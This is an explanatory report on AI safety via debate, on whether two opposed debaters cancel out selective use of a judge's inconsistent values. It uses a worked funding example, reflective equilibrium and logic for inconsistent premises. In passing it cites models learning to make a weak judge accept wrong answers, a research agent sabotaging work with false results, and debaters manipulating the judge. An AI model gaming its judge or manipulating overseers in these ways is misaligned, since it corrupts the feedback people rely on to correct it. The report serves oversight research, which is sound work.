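# Whether two opposed AI debaters cancel out selective exposure of a judge's inconsistent values

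## How AI debate works and what inconsistent values are

AI safety via debate, or debate for short, is a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue before a judge, the judge picks a winner, and developers train both systems on the verdict. The judge is a person, or a weaker AI model that stands in for one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, researchers at the AI company OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback on work that the overseer could not check alone.

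AI debate relies on factual lies being easy for an opponent to refute. But on questions about what someone ought to do, a debater has another way to win, without saying anything false. People's values often conflict, and a debater can choose to point out a real conflict in the judge's values that helps its side. Its opponent can do the same with a different conflict, so one might hope that the two efforts cancel out.

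### The game

In its simplest form the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads everything and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater tries to maximize its probability of winning. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

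The judge can simply be told to reward whichever debater gave the most useful true information. Training uses self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself. After training, users can stop at the end of the second step and take the answer without running the debate.

A debate is sequential if one debater sees and answers the other's statement within a round, and simultaneous if both write at once and see only the earlier rounds.

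Irving and colleagues rest the usefulness of debate on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this refutation advantage holds, a debater that lies will lose to one that exposes the lie, and training should push both towards honesty. The hope is that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater could gain by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as empirical and thought it might hold in some settings and fail in others. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a later study of debate on subjective questions, still described it as fundamental to the technique.

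### Why one line of argument can stand for all of them

The standard example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which had not occurred to the judge. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bali wins, and neither debater has mentioned beaches or what Alaska is like in summer.

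A complete justification for Bali would be a tree of every point, every reply to each point, and so on, far too big for a person to read. The debate follows a single path through this tree. That path is evidence about the whole tree because both debaters chose their moves to win. If Alice had known a better objection than the passport, she would have used it. Similarly, an amateur who watches one game of Go between two professionals can infer something about which of them is stronger without being able to evaluate individual moves.

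So the inference is only as good as the debaters' ability to predict which lines of argument will win. The OpenAI follow-up *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) includes a larger piece of the holiday tree and warns that debaters who predict this badly will also miss important arguments.

The reason some path should expose a lie is easiest to see when the answers to the parts of a question add up to the answer to the whole. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below some enormous number. Under the rules, she must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. Bob names that half, Alice has to split it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge can then settle the question by doing some addition and checking whether that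 number is prime, though she could never have counted all the primes herself.

Irving and colleagues generalized this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Replace the judge with a fast, error-free procedure H. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins on question q if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is some statement x that satisfies H whatever reply y Bob makes. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all". With a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. H alone can settle only the problems it can solve quickly. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues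 were clear that it was only an analogy.

Short debates also need a rule for deciding who wins. Under the single-flaw rule, a debater wins by showing one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent gave several arguments. In human competitive debating, by contrast, judges penalize a team that leaves any of its opponent's arguments unanswered. But if Bob had to answer every argument Alice made, the debate would branch again, and one path could no longer represent the whole tree. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find the rule unintuitive. A judge who learns that one of Bob's two points was misleading may still believe the other, more moving one.

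The rule works poorly when a conclusion rests on several weak pieces of evidence together. They suggested making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They also worried about questions that require weighing considerations against each other. One debater can summarize how the considerations balance, and the other can challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but they did not know whether it works in general, and a judge torn between two principles may not be combining them so simply.

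### What the evidence covers so far

On questions with known answers, recent results mostly support debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after it. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI advised the judge with no opponent, and accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others.

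In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. A model trained without an opponent soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this, but the critic needed a word limit because in early runs without one, it won almost every time by writing at length.

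Both experiments had an answer key. Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgements and tradeoffs among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed, because such tasks have no answer key to train on. Irving and colleagues left tests of value judgement to future work, and OpenAI's announcement of *AI safety via debate* (2018) said that value-laden questions with biased judges still had to be tested. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) exclude such questions from their argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

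### Winning with true statements

In the first debate experiment, the debaters could mislead the judge only by choosing what to reveal. Irving and colleagues showed two AI debaters an image of a handwritten digit and hid it from the judge, an image classifier. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could not fake. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When the debaters chose three pixels each, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if not.

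This is a very encouraging precedent for the hope that opposed debaters cancel out selective exposure. Each debater chose true things to show in order to win, and the judge did much better than with a random sample. But every image was of a particular digit, and the honest debater could show pixels from that digit. When the question is whom to save, it is not clear what would serve as the correct answer or as evidence for it.

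With human debaters, selection did more damage. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in their *Writeup* of OpenAI's debate research from late 2019, describe contests over tricky physics problems. The dishonest debater would often break the problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. They wanted the same rules for both sides, with each building a case and attacking the other's, and both moving at the same time. They also told judges to look for evidence of a lie rather than weigh the overall strength of each side, which can be much harder, but that advice helps only if a debater has lied.

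Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe the general version of the problem in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. Even when the verdict is correct, the debaters may have some freedom to choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Holland and colleagues worry about what else a debater could do with this freedom while the verdict stays correct. On a question of values, the same freedom might determine the verdict.

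### Three kinds of inconsistency

A person's values are incoherent when they cannot all be satisfied or cannot all be true. A tension is one particular conflict between two or more of the person's commitments. Incoherence comes in at least three kinds.

One kind of inconsistency is a cycle of preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. Where she tastes no difference she prefers less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and there she prefers the sweeter cup. Since she always prefers some other cup to the one she has, someone could charge her a little for each swap until she was back at her first cup with less money. The usual argument that such preferences are irrational is that they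 can be exploited in this way. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, holds that they are irrational only in some cases. In a debate, a judge with cyclic preferences has no best option for an honest debater to open with.

A second kind of inconsistency is between a general principle and a judgement about a particular case. For example, someone might believe that promises always bind, but also that a friend was right to break one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes philosophers' standard procedure for resolving such conflicts, which is to revise principles and judgements in the light of each other until they agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. She could weaken the principle about promises or decide that her friend did wrong after all, and the conflict alone does not determine which she should do.

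The third kind appears when a person's answer depends on how the question is worded. A judge might approve a health programme described by the people it would save and reject the same programme described by the people it would leave to die. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in debates, though on questions of fact. Each of 369 people read one debate over which of two suspects in a detective story was guilty. In most of the debates, one side's argument was altered to exploit a known bias, for example by adding length or professional-sounding jargon, while the evidence in the story stayed the same. The researchers applied these changes equally to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing an innocent person. Verdicts moved towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence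 interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study used only alterations that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so this figure describes rather potent examples, but it does show that wording can sway a judge even when an opponent is present.

Exposing contradictions in someone's values is an old debating tactic. *Discovering Inconsistency Through Examination Dialogues*, a paper on modeling argument, describes using it against an opponent. In AI debate, the judge is a more useful target than the opponent. Selective exposure means pointing out the real tensions in the judge's values that help one's own side and leaving out those that hurt it.

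### A judge with money for one project

Suppose a judge must fund exactly one of three projects. X treats one identified sick child. Y is a prevention programme expected to save five people, though nobody can say which five. Z is a renovation that saves nobody. She holds five commitments:

- P1: save the greater number.
- P2: never abandon an identified person to fund prevention.
- C1: last year it was right to end one patient's costly treatment to pay for road safety.
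- C2: it was right to rescue a trapped miner at a cost that would have saved more people elsewhere.
- U: saving nobody is the worst option.

U rules out Z. P1 favours Y, because five is more than one. P2 favours X, because funding Y means leaving the child untreated. So her two principles conflict on this decision, and each also contradicts one of her beliefs about the past. Road safety is prevention and last year's patient was an identified person, so C1 contradicts P2. The miner's rescue lost more lives than it saved, so C2 contradicts P1.

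Y's debater then reminds her of the patient. If ending that treatment was right, then P2, the principle that one must never abandon an identified person to fund prevention, is false. If she stands by last year's decision and gives up P2, she funds Y, because she has heard nothing against P1 and under P1 she should save five people over one.

X's debater can produce the opposite verdict just as honestly. It reminds her of the miner and argues that if that rescue was right, she does not believe in always saving the greater number. If she stands by the rescue and gives up P1, she still holds P2, which nobody has challenged. P2 forbids her to abandon the child, so she funds X.

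Both debaters told the truth, and both tensions were in the judge's values before the debate. Each debater found a flaw in the principle its opponent depended on, which the single-flaw rule rewards, and each had a reason not to mention the other tension. For Y's debater, the clash between P1 and C2 is an opposing tension, meaning a real tension in the same judge's values that favours the other side.

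The tactic depends on which commitment she drops. When reminded of the patient, she might decide that last year's decision was a mistake and keep P2, in which case Y's debater gains nothing. A skilled debater would presumably choose tensions that it expects her to resolve in its favor, and describe them in ways that make this more likely.

If she hears about both the patient and the miner and again sides with the cases, she gives up both principles. She still knows that Z is worst, but between X and Y she has one precedent resembling each, so her verdict depends on how she weighs the patient against the miner. It would be a stretch to say the two exposures cancel out without defining what that means.

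### Two meanings of cancelling out

A debate has adversarial symmetry when both debaters have the same information, moves, speaking time and skill, but opposite interests. The question is whether this symmetry is enough to cancel out selective exposure, and "cancel out" can mean two things.

Canceling out can mean that the debaters have equal chances of winning, so swapping their places would leave the odds unchanged. Or it can mean that the judge reaches the verdict she would reach after weighing all the tensions in her values, regardless of which ones the debaters raise. This report calls the second, stronger result neutralization. If T is the full set of real tensions in her values, S is the set the debaters actually raise, and v gives her verdict after considering a set, then neutralization requires v(S) = v(T) for every S that the debate could produce.

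Debaters can have equal chances of winning without neutralization. Suppose the judge will consider only one tension, and a fair coin decides which debater may raise it. The procedure is fair to both debaters, who each win half the time, but whether the child gets treated depends on the coin. Neutralization can also be complete when the chances are unequal. If the judge would choose Y after weighing everything, and the debate always ends in Y, the debater defending X loses every time.

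Irving and colleagues discuss ways to give both debaters an equal chance of winning. Using the same model for both equalizes their skill. To remove any advantage from speaking first or second, they suggest simultaneous statements, two debates with the order reversed, or a points bonus like the one that compensates the second player in Go. These remedies make the game fairer, but the verdict might still have been different if the debaters had raised other tensions in the judge's values.

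They also propose asking for the judge's opinion at different points in the debate, a check that bears on neutralization. They write that the model is not working if each new statement still swings her to the other side at the end of the debate. A judge who moves to Y on hearing about the patient, to X on hearing about the miner, and back again at the next reminder would fail this check. Passing would show less than failing, because her opinion could also settle if both debaters left out the same tension.

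## What it means for the honest side to win when there is no correct answer

Neutralization can be complete even on a question with no correct answer. But the original promise of debate was that the honest side would win. On a factual question, the honest side is the debater whose answer is correct. When the choice is between a sick child and a prevention programme, it is much less clear which debater is the honest side, or whether either is.

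### The computation behind the debate

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues contains a detailed argument that debate rewards correct answers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. A developer who trained it through debate would have to defend four claims:

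1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small after deployment, because training continues.
4. The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

Nobody can check the claim about wrong answers by comparing the system's answers with the truth, because debate is for questions that people cannot reliably answer. All four researchers work at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which explains a way around this in a forum version of the sketch. It compares the debate with an imaginary computation called M, in which a human judge, or a model simulating one, decides every path through the whole tree of arguments. M would take too much computation to run, but if well-trained debaters give the same answers as M, and M's answers are mostly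 true, then the debaters' answers are mostly true as well.

Either half of this argument can fail without the other. In a forum comment, Irving, one of the four, described debate as a way to speed up the evaluation of a large computation, and pointed out that systematic human bias can break the computation itself. A debate that matched M perfectly would then reproduce M's mistakes.

Neutralization resembles the first half, matching M. M covers every argument, and so every tension in the judge's values, so a debate that always matched it would give the same verdict whichever tensions the debaters chose to raise. That verdict could still be wrong if M itself is not trustworthy, and UK AISI lists several ways it might not be. Random mistakes by judges should average out over training, but systematic ones will not. In mathematics, researchers can compare judges' verdicts with known answers. Elsewhere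 they can check only whether the verdicts look roughly reasonable and whether judges show known biases. M also has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities it starts from do not change its result. UK AISI was not sure how to support this and left the space for evidence blank.

### What M would do with inconsistent values

The sketch equates honesty with giving correct answers, and it covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, such as how a piece of software should cache context. Buhl and colleagues leave out questions that involve value judgements and expect people to have less systematic bias on the questions that remain. Inconsistent values are therefore a problem only for extending their argument to value judgements, which they never claimed to do.

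The sketch does touch on something close to selective exposure, though. In a footnote, UK AISI concedes that a debate over whether a research paper contains untrue claims might miss poor framing or claims that are true but subtly misleading.

Suppose someone could run M on the judge who has money for one project. M would elicit her views on the patient, the miner and both principles, and she would sincerely stand by all four, although they cannot all be true. Even with all the information, M would still need a rule for turning it into a verdict.

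Such a rule could easily be unstable. For example, M might fund Y, the prevention programme, whenever the judge is more confident about the patient than about the miner, and otherwise fund X, the child's treatment. If her confidence is 80% for the patient and 79% for the miner, M picks Y. If her confidence about the patient were two points lower, M would pick X. The sketch assumes a version of debate that would return no answer to a question like this.

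Splitting a debate into small pieces may also hide a conflict between the judge's values from her. Marie Buhl, posting as Marie_DB, expected debate to produce better judgements than direct supervision because the debaters find the flaws, leaving the judge only to evaluate them, and because she looks at a single subclaim instead of the whole case. These are good reasons on technical questions, but on questions of value, a judge who sees one subclaim at a time could endorse saving the greater number in one debate and never abandoning an identified person in the next, without noticing that the two conflict. UK AISI describes a similar problem, in which a debater might define the same term differently in different subclaims, and M might miss this if judges see only the ends of the paths.

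An honest win on values therefore needs a standard other than an answer key. Four candidates are a moral truth, the debater's own belief, the view the judge would hold after full reflection, and an answer that holds no matter how she resolves the inconsistencies in her values.

### A moral truth

Suppose there are moral facts, which are true regardless of what anyone thinks, and one of them is that the money should go to Y. Then Y's debater is the honest side, and X's debater is defending a falsehood, much as Alice was when she miscounted the primes. This interpretation is closest to the safety case, because "correct" keeps its ordinary meaning.

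Whether an honest side always exists then depends on an old dispute between moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts, and anti-realists, who deny it. Even a realist may think that some choices are ties, or that nobody can rank saving this child against preventing those five deaths. In that case, both debaters are wrong if each insists that the judge must fund its project.

A bigger difficulty for debate is connecting the verdict to the moral truth. If Alice's count is false, the error has to surface at some number the judge can check, but nothing guarantees that a false moral answer leads back to something she can recognize as false. If Y is the right answer but her firmest convictions support X, the honest debater may well lose, even if the debaters raise every tension and she weighs them all carefully. The debate would then have fully neutralized selective exposure and still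 produced the wrong verdict. Conversely, if X's debater failed to think of the miner, one-sided exposure would lead the judge to the right answer.

Developers also could not easily find out how often this happens. Trial debates on moral questions where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, would help little because a judge is not torn on those questions. Good results there would be weak evidence about questions on which the judge is torn and selective exposure could sway the verdict.

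### What the debater believes

A debater could also count as honest if it argues for the answer it believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the study of subjective questions, uses roughly this standard, and the researchers measured the models' beliefs before the debates.

By this standard, a debate can have no honest side, one, or two. Two copies of the same model will usually believe the same thing. If the rules assign them opposite answers, at most one is sincere, and neither is if the model thinks both projects are equally good. If they can choose their own answers, both might honestly say Y, which leaves them nothing to debate. Two different models might sincerely disagree, in which case both sides are honest.

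Sincerity also does little to prevent selective exposure. A debater that believes in Y can still give the judge a one-sided picture of her own values by reminding her of the patient and never mentioning the miner, just as a lawyer convinced of a client's innocence may keep quiet about an awkward fact.

It is also hard to see why the sincere side would tend to win. Developers reward debaters based on the judge's verdict, and a model's opinion about X and Y need not be connected to what this judge values. Telling a model to argue for what it believes also doesn't settle which project it should defend, because it might believe both that Y is morally right and that this judge would choose X after thinking it through.

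### What the judge would say after full reflection

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell proposed aiming for the answers people would give in reflective equilibrium, though they doubted that this is well defined for humans. By this standard, the honest debater would defend the answer the judge would give once her principles and her judgements about cases fitted together. The standard is attractive in a debate about her values because it comes from her. It also suits M rather well, because a computation that goes through every argument looks like a mechanical version of what philosophers call "wide" reflective equilibrium, in which the person has also considered rival theories and the arguments for them.

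The political philosopher John Rawls, who gave reflective equilibrium its name, asked in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) whether such a state exists and whether it is unique, and left both questions open. The judge's case shows how uniqueness can fail. Three pairs of her commitments conflict: P1 (save the greater number) with P2 (never abandon an identified person to fund prevention), P2 with C1 (the patient), and P1 with C2 (the miner). U, her view that saving nobody is the worst option, conflicts with none of them. Suppose she gives up no more than she has to, so that she could not take back anything she has dropped without contradicting herself again. She can then end up in any of three positions:

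| She keeps | She gives up | She funds |
|---|---|---|
| U, P1, C1 | P2, C2 | Y |
| U, P2, C2 | P1, C1 | X |
| U, C1, C2 | P1, P2 | X or Y, depending on how she weighs the two cases |

Which one she reaches may depend on where she starts. If she thinks about the patient first, and so drops P2 and relies on P1, she may decide when she then considers the miner that the rescue was a mistake. Starting with the miner can lead her to X in the same way. In both cases she has reasoned carefully and her remaining commitments fit together.

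She could also look for a better principle that fits both past decisions. Say the miner was in immediate danger, as the child is now, but last year's patient was not. One principle would be to rescue anyone in immediate danger and otherwise save the greater number. Another would be to rescue people who get hurt doing dangerous work for others and otherwise save the greater number. Both fit the past decisions, but the first favours X and the second favours Y. More past cases would rule out some principles, but might not narrow them down to one.

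By this standard, there is an honest side if every careful route leads her to the same project. If the routes lead to different projects, each debater can point to a route that makes it the honest side. Developers could avoid this by specifying one route, such as having her consider all her commitments at once and drop those she is least sure of. There would then usually be an answer, but it would partly depend on the developers' choice, since a different procedure might have given the other answer.

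Julian Michael, who has run debate experiments, made a more practical objection in October 2024. He said there is no oversight signal, meaning feedback that developers can train on, for a person's idealized values. Developers can get verdicts only from the present judge, inconsistencies included, and not from the person she would become after full reflection, so training on her verdicts rewards whatever persuades her today.

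They cannot run M either, but in mathematics they can compare some debate verdicts with answers they already know. The closest equivalent for values might be to pay people to deliberate for months and see what they conclude. This would give some evidence about the effects of longer reflection, but not about its end point, and it would be hard to use if people who started with similar views reached very different conclusions. Michael's objection leaves open whether an idealized answer exists. If one does, training can reach it only through the verdicts of a judge who has not done that reflection, and selective exposure can sway those verdicts.

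### Whether moral deliberation is debate's problem

In a 2025 discussion under UK AISI's forum post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, raised much the same difficulty. He worried that debates would confront judges, real or simulated, with questions unlike any they had considered before. He thought people handle such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow and may be hard for machines to learn. Dai had explained this pessimism in an earlier post, *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*.

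Marie_DB asked why it would not be enough to keep the questions similar after deployment and continue training. Dai replied that the problem could start during the debaters' own training. A person may give a confused answer to a new type of question, or a debater may stumble on a strange input that works on the person like a jailbreak.

Irving broadly agreed with Dai's concerns. He hoped for forms of debate that report uncertainty when they take judges too far from the questions people usually get right. But he accepted that debate would not be competitive if the questions on which people need AI advice are too far from those they usually get right, and debaters cannot work up to them from easier ones.

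Dai's later comments bear more directly on reflective equilibrium. He wrote that human philosophy is path dependent, in that people are prone to accept wrong ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. His example was the split of Western philosophy into analytic and continental traditions. He hoped that people left to themselves still make progress, but thought the process "probably can't withstand much external optimization pressure." Two AI debaters trained to persuade a judge would apply a lot of that pressure.

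Another commenter strongly disagreed that this was a problem for debate. The commenter distinguished questions whose true answer takes a lot of computation to find from questions with no true answer, such as those in ethics, where people have to weigh their intuitions against each other and discover what they want. The commenter agreed that choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation could squander most of the value of the future, but said this seemed a separate problem from getting debate to work in the technical sense.

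This is right for the sketch as written, because the sketch leaves out value judgements. It is less convincing when the debate is about a question like the choice between X and Y. The debate would then be the moral deliberation, or a large part of it, and the debaters would be choosing which of the judge's intuitions she weighs against each other, so nobody could get the debate right first and settle the deliberation afterwards.

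Someone else in the discussion found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would converge on conveying subtle truths rather than on a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge." Marie_DB was also unsure, but thought that splitting a debate into small steps makes honesty more likely to win, because a debater can lose on a single inconsistency. That helps when the inconsistency is in a debater's own case, but here it is in the judge's values, and both debaters can use it.

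### The determinate answer

An answer is determinate if it holds under every acceptable way of making the judge's values consistent. She keeps U in all three positions in the table, so she never funds Z, the renovation that saves nobody. It is therefore determinate that Z is the wrong choice, and a debater defending Z cannot be the honest side. The choice between X and Y has no determinate answer, because one position leads to Y and another to X.

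This depends on which positions count as acceptable. If she could never give up P1, only the first position would remain, and Y would be determinate. If she were certain only that last year's decision about the patient was right, she could still either keep P1 or drop both principles, so the choice would stay open. She can decide what she is unwilling to give up, but the debaters will presumably try to influence that decision too.

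If the debaters must defend X or Y, neither side is the honest one. If the rules also allow the answer "your values do not settle this", that is the honest answer here. With this option, there is always an honest answer as long as it is clear which positions are acceptable, because those positions either all lead to the same project or they do not.

A false claim of this kind is also open to refutation. Let R be the set of acceptable positions. Y is determinate if

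∀r ∈ R, r favours Y.

If Y's debater makes this claim falsely, at least one r does not favour Y. The opponent can describe that r to the judge, in which the judge keeps P2 and the miner, gives up P1 and the patient, and funds the child's treatment. Y's debater can answer that this position contains a hidden contradiction, but then it has to name the contradiction, much as in the debate about primes.

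The judge would struggle to do this search alone. If she had twenty separate pairs of conflicting commitments and had to drop one from each pair, she would have 2²⁰ positions to consider, over a million. So debate could be quite useful for finding out whether her values settle a question. It would work less well when the debaters disagree about whether a position is acceptable, since that may itself be a value judgement.

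Selective exposure should do less damage when a question has a determinate answer. The debaters can influence which commitments the judge drops, but she reaches the same verdict as long as she ends up in an acceptable position. She would still not fund the renovation, however cleverly Z's debater chose its reminders.

She may not get that far in a short debate, though. Suppose she has two contradictory reasons for choosing Y, either of which would be enough. She would fund Y whichever one she kept, so Y is determinate. But X's debater truthfully points out the contradiction, and time runs out while she is doubting both reasons, so she funds X.

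## Why an exposed inconsistency cannot be refuted like a lie

If X's debater had lied about the judge's reasons, Y's debater could have exposed the lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two people debate whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge can't see the photograph, and each debater may reveal one pixel of it. Alice, who is honest, says the centre of a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to argue that the animal is a dog, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs a new lie to protect each old one, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. The researchers played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

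When Y's debater reminds the judge that they approved of ending a patient's treatment to pay for road safety, X's debater can only confirm the claim, however long it examines it. Y's debater left out the miner, but no checkable fact, like a pixel in an image, would show that omission to be false.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* notes that when a question has a known answer, lying amounts to defending the wrong one. In experiments on such questions, the debater with the wrong answer will usually have to say something false at some point. In the choice between the sick child and the prevention programme, neither debater has to say anything false. Checking individual statements doesn't solve this problem. Holland and colleagues found in a formal model that a debater could keep every report accurate enough to pass inspection and still convey extra information by choosing among the acceptable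 reports.

Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater reveals it. X's debater could complain that its opponent hid the miner. But X's debater did not intend to mention the patient, so the complaint applies equally to both. Irving and colleagues also thought someone could easily believe that debate works for questions about cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

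### Four replies to a true reminder

Suppose Y's debater tells the judge that P2, the principle against abandoning an identified person to fund prevention, contradicts her decision about the patient. X's debater can reply in four ways.

The other debater can argue that the conflict is only apparent. If the hospital's records show that the treatment had already stopped working, for example, then ending it did not abandon the patient, C1 never contradicted P2, and the judge can confirm this by reading the records. This reply works much like the refutation of a lie. It also works if the judge never really held one of the two commitments. The philosopher Davidson's *Plato's Philosopher* describes how Socrates insisted that people answer him with their real opinions, and an AI debater's reminder likewise has no force against a view the judge doesn't hold.

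X's debater might give a version of the same reply that is harder to check, saying that P2 was only ever about people in immediate danger and that the patient was not in immediate danger. The judge can check that the narrower principle fits both the patient and the child, but whether immediate danger should make a moral difference is a value judgement. She may also suspect that the debater invented the distinction to save its case.

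Alternatively, X's debater can accept the conflict and ask her to give up the other commitment: last year's decision was a mistake, and P2 stands. Nothing in the reminder rules this out. All that the conflict establishes is

¬(P2 ∧ C1),

meaning that P2 and C1 are not both true. This is equivalent to "if C1, then not P2", which is what Y's debater told her, and also to "if P2, then not C1", which is what X's debater now says. She can verify that dropping either one removes this conflict, but no amount of checking the conflict itself will tell her which to drop.

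This is an old problem with Socrates' method of questioning. Socrates would get someone to state a thesis, draw out further opinions that contradicted it, and conclude that the thesis was false. John Cooper points out in Routledge's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) that this is a logical mistake, because the contradiction shows only that at least one of the statements is false. When Euthyphro defined the pious as whatever pleases all the gods and then accepted ideas that contradicted this, Socrates asked him for a new definition. Euthyphro could have kept the definition and reconsidered the other ideas. Cooper thinks Socrates was satisfied because those ideas seemed so plausible to everyone present, and he was willing to think again if someone challenged them. In a debate, the opposing debater can make that challenge, which is an advantage over a single questioner. But the judge still has to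 decide which belief to give up, and Davidson warns that making one's beliefs consistent may reduce one's knowledge as easily as increase it.

X's debater can also raise an opposing contradiction by reminding the judge of the miner. She can check that this one is real too, but it doesn't remove the contradiction between P2 and the patient. She now has to decide how much each should count, which is easy only if their weights simply add up.

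Finally, X's debater can object that the case for Y has the same flaw. Y's debater assumed that the judge must give up a principle if it contradicts a decision she stands by. She would then also have to give up P1, the principle of saving the greater number, because it contradicts her decision about the miner. X's debater raised the miner before as an opposing tension, but here it uses the same facts only to show that the reminder about the patient is no reason to prefer Y. The judge can check whether the accusation applies to both sides. If it does, this reply removes Y's advantage without giving X one.

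Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995) opens with an exchange of this kind. Two people from countries at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. One blames the other's government for not recognizing his own, and the other replies that neither government recognizes the other. Dung observes that neither speaker can now claim victory without hurting his own position. The first speaker then calls the other government terrorist, which would justify his own side's refusal, and so has the last word. Y's debater could look for a similar difference, and might say that the judge decided about the miner in minutes and about the patient after months of thought. She can check the dates, but she still has to judge whether the slower decision is the better guide.

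### What follows from inconsistent commitments

Classical logic doesn't help with the judge's values as they stand, because a contradiction implies every statement. Her five commitments together therefore imply that she should fund the renovation, which is absurd. Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, developed a way to determine what follows from an inconsistent set.

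Their method uses maximal consistent subsets. Let K be the full set of commitments. A subset M of K is maximal consistent if M is consistent but adding any other member of K would make it inconsistent.

For the judge, taking the facts about the three projects as given, the conflicts form a chain in which each commitment contradicts its neighbours:

C1 — P2 — P1 — C2

U conflicts with nothing and belongs in every maximal consistent subset. A consistent subset cannot contain two neighbours, so the maximal ones are the three positions that she might reach by careful reflection:

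- {P1, C1, U}, which supports Y;
- {P2, C2, U}, which supports X;
- {C1, C2, U}, which supports neither X nor Y over the other.

All three reject Z.

Rescher and Manor call a statement a weak consequence of a set of statements if at least one of the set's maximal consistent subsets implies it, and an inevitable consequence if all of them do. "Fund X" and "fund Y" are weak consequences of the judge's values, while "do not fund Z" is an inevitable one. If every maximal consistent subset is an acceptable position, a determinate answer is the same thing as an inevitable consequence.

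So two opposed debaters can settle the case against Z. Suppose one defends the renovation and the other defends the child's treatment. The debater for X can rely on U alone. Its opponent may truthfully bring up the patient, which casts doubt on P2, but the case against Z doesn't depend on P2. Nothing else the judge believes contradicts U, so Z's debater has no real tension to raise against it.

There is no such line of argument between X and Y. Each debater can truthfully say that a consistent part of the judge's values supports its project, and logic does not rank the parts. Rescher and Manor thought there were too many weak consequences, since these can contradict one another, and too few inevitable ones. They compromised by preferring some of the subsets and accepting whatever follows from all of those. But this requires a criterion for preferring them, and the obvious one, keeping as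 many commitments as possible, fails here because each subset keeps three.

### Every case for X or Y has a flaw

This is a problem for the single-flaw rule, under which a debater wins by showing one flaw in the opponent's case. On a factual question, the rule is fair to a careful, honest debater. True statements never contradict each other, so a case built only from truths has no contradiction for an opponent to find. A case built from inconsistent values may contain one even when the debater is careful and honest.

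It helps to be exact about what a case is. *Identifying the Class of Maxi-Consistent Operators in Argumentation* (2014), a paper on formal argumentation, treats an argument as a conclusion together with a consistent set of premises that implies it and contains nothing superfluous. Suppose a debater argues for an answer from premises that the judge accepts, but the answer is not an inevitable consequence of her commitments. Then the opponent can always find a flaw:

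1. Some maximal consistent subset M does not imply the answer.
2. M therefore lacks at least one of the debater's premises, because if it had them all it would imply the answer.
3. M is maximal, so adding the missing premise would make it inconsistent.
4. The opponent can therefore point to commitments in M that contradict the premise, and the judge sincerely holds all of them.

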